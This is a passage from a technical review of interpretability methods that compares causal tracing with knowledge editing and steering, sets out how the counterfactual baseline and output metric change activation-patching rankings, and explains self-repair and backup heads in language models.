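If patching finds the place where a model stores a fact, then changing that place should be a good way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues used this reasoning when they designed ROME, a method that edits a single MLP layer. ROME treats the layer's second weight matrix, *W*, as a lookup table. A vector *k* that represents the subject, such as the Space Needle, retrieves a vector *v* that carries facts about it. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME adds a small update Δ so that the same *k* retrieves a new vector:

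$$(W + \Delta)k \approx v^*$$

Meng and colleagues chose the layer from their causal tracing results, averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing also predicts edit success for individual facts. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and 652 facts that it could complete correctly. For each fact they restored MLP activations in windows of five adjacent layers and recorded the largest effect at any token. They then edited the fact at each of nine layers and calculated a rewrite score:

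$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the new, false answer, so a score of 1 means that the edit worked completely.

At layer 6, ROME's default layer for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had large tracing effects at layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits at layers 4–9 changed them successfully. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

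Part of this result may reflect how easy the edits were. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably came from the lower scores at the last layer.

But Hase and colleagues also repeated the analysis with four editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the right answer from a prompt with noise added to the subject. Across these combinations, the edited layer explained 58.5% of the variance in editing success on average. That left far more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing effects were only weakly linked to editing success even when the goal was to force the right answer from a noisy prompt, the goal most like causal tracing. The study covered short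 factual prompts and two models, both small by present standards.

Later results vary from model to model. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides, rather than predicting one token after another, as most language models do. In both of their main models, LLaDA (eight billion parameters) and Dream (seven billion), tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. They then moved a four-layer editing window through each network and compared editing success with the tracing effects. The rank correlation across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. Dream's tracing effects declined after the early-to-middle layers, but edits still worked well across a much wider range of layers.

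Unreliable tracing doesn't seem to explain the low figure. Park and Jo also located the facts in Dream with a gradient-based estimate and by setting MLP outputs to zero, and the results of each method had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the tracing results.

The high correlation in LLaDA is compatible with the near-zero results from GPT-J because the two studies made different comparisons. Park and Jo compared averages for each layer, using one set of facts for tracing and another for editing, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. The same layers can have the largest tracing effects and the best editing results on average, even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help to choose where to edit it.

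Tracing effects and editing success also agree to some extent in other models. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take speech as well as text, reports better edits at the layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the layers chosen by tracing beat editing the last three layers on four of five measures. But three of those margins were under half a percentage point, and another fixed choice, such as the middle layers, might have done as well as the layers chosen by tracing.

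The layer that tracing identifies for a single fact can also change with the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced several versions of the same fact in GPT-2 XL. The correct completion for all three prompts below is "Paris".

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
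| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

Tracing pointed to layer 18 for one way of asking for the Space Needle's city and layer 14 for another, so it's unclear which layer to edit with a method that changes only one. However, Benz and colleagues tried only a few hand-picked facts, and the traces tended to fall in the same broad region, so tracing may still be a reasonable way to find that region.

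### Does it tell you where to steer?

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers often treat successful steering as confirmation that they have found the right components. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how strongly successful steering supports that conclusion.

They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. They trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They first steered the model by adding the average difference between a head's activations on true and false answers. Steering the 16 selected heads improved the answers much more than steering 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect.

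Wang and Veitch then replaced this simple edit with one optimised to favour true answers over false ones, still changing only the chosen heads. Editing the 16 selected heads now worked about as well as training all the attention layers, but editing a random set of 16 often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five also matched the full training, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

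The first experiment included a random control but was still misleading, probably because it used the same activations to select the heads and to compute the edit. A head with a poor probe would also have had a poor estimate of its steering direction. Wang and Veitch's study shows that a behaviour can be easy to change at a location that has no special connection to it, but it doesn't test a ranking by patching effect, because they selected heads by probe accuracy.

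Conversely, steering can fail at a location that appears to be right. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and gets the rest of the arithmetic right. They tested five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on determinants and integration by parts. In one case, a model gave 323 as the determinant of a matrix when the answer was 83.

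To see when the wrong sign appeared, they converted the residual stream at each layer into token scores (the logit lens). Depending on the model and task, the wrong sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70–100% of errors. They then subtracted a "minus" direction at the late layers that contributed most to the sign. On errors not used to design the intervention, this changed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs (93%) in Llama-3.3-70B on integration, but only about 4% in Phi-4 on either task. Yet Phi-4 had some of the most consistent late peaks, with 97% of its determinant errors and all of its integration errors peaking in the last quarter. Subtracting random directions of the same size changed one of 923 signs across all the models.

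Phi-4 resisted because about 15 late layers helped to write the sign, and the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits on determinants. This makes the title's claim less surprising. A late peak shows roughly when the sign becomes visible in the residual stream, but it doesn't show that a few components are responsible for it. If localisation means finding a few components, Phi-4's errors were poorly localised.

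Successful steering didn't isolate the errors either. In Llama, subtracting the "minus" direction also broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs on determinants, but none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction encoded the sign and didn't distinguish wrong minuses from right ones. Agarwal and colleagues also replaced one layer's activation just before the sign with an average from correct runs, which repaired almost no errors, although the opposite swap broke most correct answers in one model.

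They suggest that layers which always push towards minus are easier to steer than layers which amplify whichever sign is already ahead. Their results don't support this well. Llama was their clearest amplifier and Qwen-2.5-72B their clearest case of a fixed push towards minus, but steering changed 81% of Llama's wrong minus signs on integration and only 37% of Qwen's.

Changing a model's weights may fail even at a place where steering its activations works. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied AI agents that ask needless questions, such as which draft to send to Sam when only one draft is addressed to Sam. In five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, they trained a probe to predict whether the agent would ask, then shifted the activation along the probe's direction at the last token of the prompt. At the best layer, this turned 72–100% of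 the needless questions into direct actions. Steering changed Phi-4's behaviour in all 24 cases, although the model had hardly responded in the sign experiments, so resistance to steering depends on the behaviour as well as the model.

The high rates also required pushing the activation well past the average it had when the agent acted without asking. When Zavattari and colleagues moved it only as far as that average, they changed 12–20% of the questions in four models and 75% in Phi-4. The strongest result therefore shows that the location can control the decision, but not that the model normally decides by reaching such values.

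Zavattari and colleagues then tried to make the correction permanent by training a small set of additional weights, either only in the layers where steering had worked or in all layers, on the same data. Training only the selected layers was reliably better in one model, Qwen2.5-3B, where training all layers made the agent stop asking some questions it should have asked. Training all layers was better in three other models, and in Phi-4 the result changed from one run to the next. The researchers had written down a rule for predicting which version would do better, but it failed on a new model, and so did their revised rule.

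### Why a mismatch doesn't refute the localisation

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing and editing address different questions: where a model carries information about a fact while it processes an ordinary prompt, and where a change to the weights will best produce a different answer. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong.

The layer where an edit works can differ from the layers that supply the fact because components add to a shared residual stream. Suppose the model normally retrieves "Seattle" in layers 12 to 16. An edit at layer 6 can add a vector that favors "Paris", and later layers receive it along with everything else in the stream. If its effect is strong enough, it overrides "Seattle" without changing the layers that supply it. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some of them happen to do so.

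Tracing was also no real help in showing where to erase a fact, even though erasing a fact seems to require finding it first. But erasing a fact in these experiments meant changing the weights until the right answer became improbable. An edit can do that by suppressing the answer on its way to the output while leaving the stored information in place.

An edit can also fail for reasons unrelated to its location. Park and Jo's edits to LLaDA succeeded 92% of the time when the new answer was one token long, but only 27% of the time when it was four tokens long. They had optimised the edit for a completely masked answer, but the model fills in a longer answer one token at a time. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation raised success to 73%, with the edited layers unchanged. Someone who saw only the 27% might have wrongly blamed the choice of layers.

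A successful edit may work differently from the model's normal recall. Benz and colleagues tracked GPT-2 XL's top prediction for the next word after "Elon Musk was born in" across the model's layers. In the original model, "South" (for South Africa) became the top prediction only at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the new answer, "Germany", was already the top prediction at layer 24. This is a single example, but it suggests that the edit inserted an answer rather than updating the fact that the model normally looks up.

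By the same argument, if a failed edit at a location doesn't count against that location, a successful edit there is weak evidence for it. Wang and Veitch's results with random heads show how weak that evidence can be. An edit would be more informative if it worked clearly better at the proposed location than elsewhere, with the edit optimised separately for each location.

Causal tracing has been more useful for choosing a token than for choosing a layer. Meng and colleagues got better average results from ROME at the last token of the subject than at other tokens, and Park and Jo's edits also worked best there. One exception was DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model that Park and Jo tested. The tracing effect was strongest at the first token of the subject, but edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last token and 62% at the first.

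Park and Jo chose layers by measuring editing success directly. In each of their four main models, they tried every window of four adjacent layers and kept the best. The best window was layers 4–7 in Dream and layers 7–10 in Qwen2.5, even though Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights.

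## How does the choice of counterfactual baseline change the ranking?

A patching effect measures how a model's output changes when we replace a component's actual activation with another value, called the counterfactual baseline. Changing the baseline can completely reorder a ranking, so that on the same prompt, three heads each rank first under a different baseline.

### Six common baselines

| Baseline | Replacement value | What a large effect shows | How it can take the model off its usual inputs |
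|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | The output depends on the component writing something | Components rarely output zeros, so later layers may receive a combination unlike any in training |
| Dataset mean | The component's average over a set of prompts | The output depends on how this prompt's activation differs from the average | The average of several typical values may be a value that never occurs |
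| Noise | The component's activation when some of the input words carry random noise | The output depends on what the component carries about those words | No real text produces such inputs, so every layer has to process unfamiliar values |
| Matched prompt | The activation from a prompt that differs in one chosen respect | The output depends on what the component carries about that difference | The value is natural, but it may conflict with the rest of the run |
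| Random prompt | The activation from a prompt drawn at random from a dataset | The output depends on having this prompt's activation and not another's | The same conflict, often larger because the two prompts share less |
| Optimal constant | The single value that disturbs the model's predictions least on average | The output depends on the information about the input that the component carries | Nothing keeps the value close to those the component normally produces |

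Meng and colleagues used the noise method for causal tracing. The method adds noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent words as they enter the network, typically with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The average may contain something the model needs for all text, such as generic grammar processing, an example from *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). The average also depends on the dataset. If every prompt is an IOI sentence, it will include whatever makes later layers predict a name.

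An activation taken from another prompt is one the component actually produces. For this reason, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes random-prompt patching as probably the most principled of the first four methods proposed (zero, mean, noise and random prompt). But the activation can still be inconsistent with those in the rest of the network. If one head's output comes from a sentence about Alice while the rest of the network is processing a sentence about John, later layers receive a combination that ordinary text may never produce.

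### Three heads, three rankings

In the simplest case, each head's activation is a single number that adds to the logit difference in proportion to a weight *w*. Replacing the actual activation *a* with a baseline *b* then changes the logit difference by

$$\text{effect} = w\,(a - b)$$

Suppose that all three heads below have a weight of 1.

| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on the clean prompt | 10 | 3 | 4 |
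| Average over the dataset | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation on the matched corrupted prompt | 10 | −3 | 4 |
| Effect with zero ablation | **10** | 3 | 4 |
| Effect with mean ablation | 0.5 | 3 | **4** |
| Effect with the matched prompt | 0 | **6** | 0 |

Head A writes nearly the same large value on every prompt, perhaps because it does something the model always needs. Zeroing it does the most damage, but replacing it with its average has little effect. Head C varies from prompt to prompt but has the same value on both prompts of this pair. For example, it might respond to the shop, which appears in both. Only head B responds to the difference between the two prompts, which in the IOI task could be who gives the book to whom.

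Patching between prompts detects only what differs between them, so an effect of zero for heads A and C doesn't show that the model could work without them. Head A's large effect under zero ablation also doesn't show that it helps the model choose between Mary and John.

In this linear model, patching from random prompts gives the same average effect as mean ablation, because the average difference between the original activation and the random ones equals the difference between the original and their average. The two methods can differ when the output responds non-linearly or the score ignores the sign of the change. Suppose head C's activation is 4 on half of all prompts and −4 on the other half. Mean ablation changes the output by 4, so the squared change is 16. Patching from a random prompt changes it by 0 half the time and by 8 the other half, so the average squared change is 32. *The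 Hydra Effect* distinguishes mean ablation, which inserts the average activation, from random-prompt patching, which averages the effects of many different activations.

### Patching and removal depend on different quantities

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved a general version of this disagreement. In his idealised network, components add independently to a score, and the sign of the score determines the answer. Component *i* contributes a weight β times an activation α. Patching it from a donor prompt into a receiver prompt changes the receiver's score by

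$$\beta_i\left(\alpha_i^{\text{donor}} - \alpha_i^{\text{receiver}}\right)$$

while removing it changes the score by

$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i^{\text{receiver}}$$

The effect of patching a component depends on how much its activation differs between the two prompts, while the effect of removing it depends on how high its activation is on one of them. Either quantity can be large when the other is small. Head A's activation is high but the same on both prompts, so removing the head has an effect and patching it does not.

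The reverse can also happen. Suppose two components with a weight of 1 each contribute −0.5 on the receiver prompt, for a score of −1, and 1 on the donor prompt, for a score of 2. Patching either one raises the receiver's score from −1 to 0.5, which reverses the answer. Removing either one raises it only to −0.5, which doesn't change the answer. Each component would therefore look sufficient to change the answer in a patching study, but neither would look necessary in a removal study. No later component in this network compensates for the removal, so the two methods can disagree without self-repair.

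Khemais removes components by editing weights instead of activations, but he proves that the two methods give identical results for a single component. He found a milder form of the disagreement in a small transformer trained on a synthetic lookup task. The prompt listed pairs of keys and values, then gave a marker and a token. The marker indicated whether the token was the key to look up or stood for a different key, in which case the network had to undo the substitution first. Patching the output of the first MLP layer restored a median of 104% of the donor's result and reversed the answer in 85% of cases. After he ablated the weights feeding that layer, the network still answered 57% of receiver-type prompts correctly. It got the other 43% wrong, so the layer was far from dispensable. The network is also much smaller than a practical language model.

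Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, measured both quantities in pretrained models, including GPT-2 small. They treated each layer's attention heads as one component and its MLP as another, giving 24 in all. For 500 pairs of factual prompts, they replaced each component's output at the final word with its output on another prompt or with zeros, and averaged the squared change in the logit difference. For the first MLP layer, the other prompt's output had 2.31 times as large an effect as zeros. Head B would also be affected more by wrong information than by no information. In one example, GPT-2 small correctly completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo", but when they patched in the first MLP layer's output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival, "Yahoo" fell to 95th place.

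The first MLP layer ranked first on Guo and colleagues' swap score but only ninth on a standard zero-ablation score. The scores differ both in their baseline and in how they combine changes across prompts. The second difference probably explains much of the layer's rise, because the layer also ranked first when Guo and colleagues squared the changes from zero or mean ablation.

### Noise and token replacement

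Zhang and Nanda compared corrupting a prompt with noise to replacing a word with another of the same kind. For factual recall, they used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They corrupted the subject, then restored the MLP activations at its last token, five adjacent layers at a time. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak hardly stood out with replacement. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

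The choice of baseline matters for Meng and colleagues' work on where GPT-2 XL stores facts, because their evidence for the middle MLP layers came from corrupting the input with noise. Restoring several layers together also made the peak more pronounced. With noise, windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects.

Adding noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. When Zhang and Nanda tested addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacing the numbers concentrated the effects up to four times as strongly as adding noise did. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

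For IOI sentences, they ran their sweep over the heads once with noise added to the second "John" and once with "Mary" in its place, using the same cut-off of two standard deviations each time.

| Second "John" | Output metric | Heads that appear to help | Heads that appear to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by "Mary" | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replaced by "Mary" | Probability of "Mary" | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
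| Noise added | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise added | Probability of "Mary" | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

The two corruptions gave different results for only one head, 3.0, when measured by logit difference, but for five heads by probability. The strangest result was for head 0.10, a duplicate token head that helps with the task but looked harmful under noise. Its usual attention to the first "John" largely disappeared when Zhang and Nanda added noise. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly.

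Noise also appeared to disrupt later parts of the network. On clean prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" preserved this pattern with the names swapped, but noise split the attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered all of the logit difference after replacement (a normalised effect of 1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). The same heads can therefore look half as effective under noise because the noise has also damaged something else.

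The results diverged further on another GPT-2 small task, which was to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Only two heads, 7.10 and 9.1, appeared under both corruptions on every metric. The replacement results agreed much better with earlier studies of the task.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing a word, rather than adding noise, wherever a suitable substitute exists, but they call their explanation for the differences tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer, which leaves little for a patch to restore.

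### Logit difference and probability

Zhang and Nanda found that the output metric can also change which heads stand out, depending on the corruption. After they replaced the second "John", the model gave "Mary" an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, just short of the 0.027 cut-off. With noise, the probability of "Mary" was 0.13, high enough for the same head's effect to be detected. When they replaced all the names in the sentence with three unrelated ones, the probability was just 0.0005, and neither negative name mover could be detected by probability. Both were detected by logit difference, which has no such floor. The metric also changed which words mattered in the factual prompts. With replacement, the MLP effects at the last token of the subject added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens by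 probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens mattered more by logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda trace part of the problem to how logits are converted into probabilities. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still because it changes only when one answer overtakes another. They advise calculating several metrics, which takes little extra work once the patched run is done, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

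### What later comparisons found

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) scored the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on IOI sentences under six baselines. They then correlated each baseline's ranking with the ranking from prompts whose three names were unrelated.

| Baseline | Rank correlation with the unrelated-name ranking |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Dataset mean | 0.825 |
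| Random IOI sentence | 0.828 |
| Mean over unrelated-name prompts | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 |

Zero ablation ranked the components very differently from the other baselines, whose rankings were broadly similar. Two rankings with a correlation of 0.83 across all components can still differ in the top few, which are the ones researchers usually study further.

Some conclusions don't depend much on the baseline. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backup heads by measuring a head's effect with and without other heads in place. On the IOI task, this method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with zero, mean, random-prompt and Gaussian replacement values. Ranking heads by ordinary single-head ablation scored lower and varied more, from 0.60 to 0.75, so the choice of what to measure mattered more here than the choice of baseline.

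Similarly, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models with up to four billion parameters and found that their conclusions held when they repeated their experiments with mean instead of zero ablation. But they asked whether removing one set of components does more damage than removing another, which is a less demanding test of the baseline than asking for the components' exact order.

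In a pilot experiment for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation barely distinguished between groups of five heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model solving competition mathematics problems. The paper used zero ablation for its main results and treated large effects only as evidence that the model needed the heads' complete output. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested several ways of ranking a model's parts and found that gradient-based methods that did well for patching between prompts did much worse when the unselected parts were set to zero. A method's success at predicting one kind of effect may therefore not carry over to another.

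### The prompt pair determines what patching can find

A researcher who patches from matched prompts still has to choose what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that represent its language. Patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" finds components that determine which fact about the landmark to retrieve.

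The IOI task allows the same kind of control. The table shows some ways to corrupt "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a book to", with only the names written out.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary … Mary | The right answer and its position | The names in the sentence, and the fact that one occurs twice |
| Mary, John … Mary | The right answer | Its position (second), and the repetition |
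| Alice, Bob … Alice | Both names | The position of the right answer, and the repetition |
| Alice, Bob … Charlie | The names and the repetition | The grammar, and the expectation that a name comes next |

When the corruption is a name swap, both prompts repeat a name, so any part of a head's output that signals only the repetition cancels out. This helps explain why some induction heads vanish from such rankings, although interactions between heads also contribute. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) notes that a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names gives duplicate token and induction heads nothing to act on. Comparing that prompt with an ordinary IOI sentence can therefore also capture the detection of the repeated name.

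Zhang and Nanda showed how much the choice of baseline can change the results. They replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names and kept the second "John". When they scored each head by logit difference, they found all three name movers and both negative name movers, and no other heads. The name swap had revealed only one name mover, but also three S-inhibition heads and an induction head.

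The likely reason is that "Mary" no longer appears in the new corrupted prompt. Restoring an S-inhibition head can't make the name movers attend to a name that isn't there, but restoring a name mover puts "Mary" back into the output. The two sweeps together found nine of the 26 heads in the published circuit.

Guo and colleagues varied how the prompts differed for facts, which combine a subject with a relation such as citizenship. They patched between prompts that differed in both, only in the subject, or only in the relation, using 141 pairs of each type. The first MLP layer scored 0.214 when both differed, 0.172 when only the relation differed, and 0.081 when only the subject differed. The attention heads in layer 9 scored 0.067 when both differed, about the same when only the subject differed, and 0.014 when only the relation differed. So the MLP layer's effect was about 12 times that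 of these heads when only the relation differed, but just slightly larger when only the subject differed.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) write in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". They studied multiple-choice questions, where a model has to find the right answer and then name its letter. They corrupted prompts either by changing the right answer's letter or by moving its text to a different option. They then patched the residual stream at the line break after an option, matching the options by letter. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this restored 94% of the right letter's lost logit when the letter had changed, but 18% when the text had moved. In Qwen3-8B the order reversed, with 72% and 91% respectively, so which corruption makes a location look more important can depend on the model.

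For a first search, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts that differ only slightly, because small differences show more precisely what each component responds to. To test a complete circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit should handle.

### Is one baseline right in principle?

Li and Janson argue that the optimal constant is the right baseline for measuring importance. They ask how well a model could perform a task without the information that a component supplies. Replacing an activation can do two kinds of harm. It deletes information about the current prompt, and it can also mislead later components by inserting information about a different prompt or a value that makes no sense alongside the others. They call the second effect spoofing, and want to count as little of it as possible. Their baseline is the constant

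$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

where *M(x)* is the model's normal prediction for prompt *x*, *M*ₐ*(x)* is its prediction with the component fixed at *a*, and the loss 𝓛 measures how far apart they are. The expectation averages this loss over the task's prompts. In practice, they start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Zeros, the dataset mean and a random prompt's activation are all replacements that don't depend on the current prompt. Each is either a constant or a random choice among constants. A random choice gives the average of those constants' losses, which can't be lower than the loss of the best constant, so the optimal constant gives the smallest effect of any such method. All of these methods delete everything the component carries about the prompt, so any effect beyond that minimum must come from spoofing.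 On IOI sentences, the median component's effect under the optimal constant was 33% of its effect under mean ablation, 18% of its effect with random prompts and 11% of its effect under zero ablation. By this reasoning, spoofing caused most of the effect measured with those three baselines.

The proof shows which constant damages the model's performance least, but not which question a researcher should ask. In a name swap, the researcher deliberately misleads the model by inserting information about the wrong person, to see which heads carry it. An optimal constant removes everything a head contributes about the prompt, so it can't separate information about who receives the book from information about, say, where the people went. In the three-head example, with squared error as the loss, the optimal constant is the mean, which ranks head C first instead of the head that distinguishes the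 two prompts.

The constant also depends on the chosen loss and set of prompts, so a component's measured importance can change with either. The high correlation with the unrelated-name ranking can't show that optimal ablation is better than patching from contrasting prompts, because that comparison uses the contrasting prompts as its standard. Li and Janson instead support that claim by ablating everything outside a circuit. Optimal constants left the circuit's predictions much closer to the full model's than contrasting prompts did, even though the constants removed at least as much information.

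The objections to contrasting prompts are mostly practical. Researchers have to design the pairs for every task, the two prompts usually need to match token by token, and for some tasks there is no natural contrasting prompt. The corrupted prompt also shares most of its words with the clean one, so its activations may still contain some information about the answer.

When no contrasting prompt is available, researchers often use cruder baselines. Nadaf suggests zero ablation with a check for unusual activations, while Zhang and Nanda would consider noise. The IOI comparison suggests that the optimal constant is a better substitute than zeros, since its ranking was much closer to the one from contrasting prompts. That evidence comes from a single task in GPT-2 small, and good contrasting prompts are easy to write for that task.

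## How do backup components and interactions distort the ranking?

A component's patching effect depends on what the other components are doing. If another head takes over when a researcher removes the one under study, the removed head looks less important than it was, and the head that took over shows almost no effect. For example, on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, one of the three name movers ranks second of 144 heads by denoising but 142nd by noising.

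### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found that knocking out all three name movers, the heads that copy the answer into the output, lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads had started to copy the name instead. *Conditional Co-Ablation* later measured this compensation on a single sentence template. Zeroing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together had 1.9 times the effect of removing them separately and adding the results.

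When a component is removed, later components can make up part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* reports self-repair in a language model with seven billion parameters, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each attention layer, the study compared the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer with how much that logit fell when activations from other prompts replaced the layer's output. In most layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. Without self-repair, it should be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output may also disrupt later layers that use it.

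Two changes in later layers accounted for the gap. Another attention layer contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. The seven-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, so self-repair must have at least one other source.

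Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit when the head is gone, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect on that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed it. The amount varied widely from token to token, from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

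Some of this repair involves no backup head. Before the residual stream becomes logits, a step called LayerNorm divides it by a number *S* that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, and dividing by the smaller number *S′* enlarges everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. Zeroing a head can change the stream's length especially strongly. Zeroing one last-layer head in a small model sometimes raised the correct token's logit,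 even though the head had been adding to it.

More of the repair comes from neurons that normally cancel part of what an earlier head wrote. If the head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The model has no backup component that it switches on in either case. Rushing and Nanda suggest that much self-repair could be a side effect of putting a network into states that never occurred in training.

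Rushing and Nanda argue that backups do limited damage to rankings. A researcher looking for a circuit needs to know whether a component is important, and the exact size of its effect matters less. A few components have much larger effects than all the others, so losing even a large fraction of an effect rarely changes whether a component counts as important. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly argue that if backups compensate for 70% of a large effect, the remaining 30% usually still stands out. Rushing and Nanda make exceptions for borderline components and for narrow tasks on which backups may compensate for the whole effect.

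This argument supports the shortlist more than the order within it. Suppose head X contributes 3, head Y contributes 1 and every other head contributes 0.05. If backups make up for 70% of X and nothing makes up for Y, their measured effects are 0.9 and 1. Both are still far larger than the rest, but Y now ranks first. Self-repair seems to be this uneven, since Rushing and Nanda informally observed that previous token and induction heads don't appear to benefit from it. The IOI task may be one of the exceptions, because removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

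### Causes that hide each other

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem with defining a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their examples to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this definition neither rock caused it to break. This is called overdetermination. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's, like a backup head, would have broken the bottle a moment later if hers had missed.

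In a network, overdetermination could arise wherever a component's response levels off. Suppose two neurons feed a component whose output can't exceed 1. Either neuron alone brings the output to 0.95, and both together bring it to 1. Removing one neuron lowers the output by only 0.05, so each would rank near the bottom, even though removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher can remove the components already found and see which others start to matter. Mueller expects ordinary ablation to find the component that acts first, but this only works if the backup is incomplete, since a perfect backup would hide both components. With overdetermination, there is no obvious component to remove first, and testing every combination is impossible in any sizable network.

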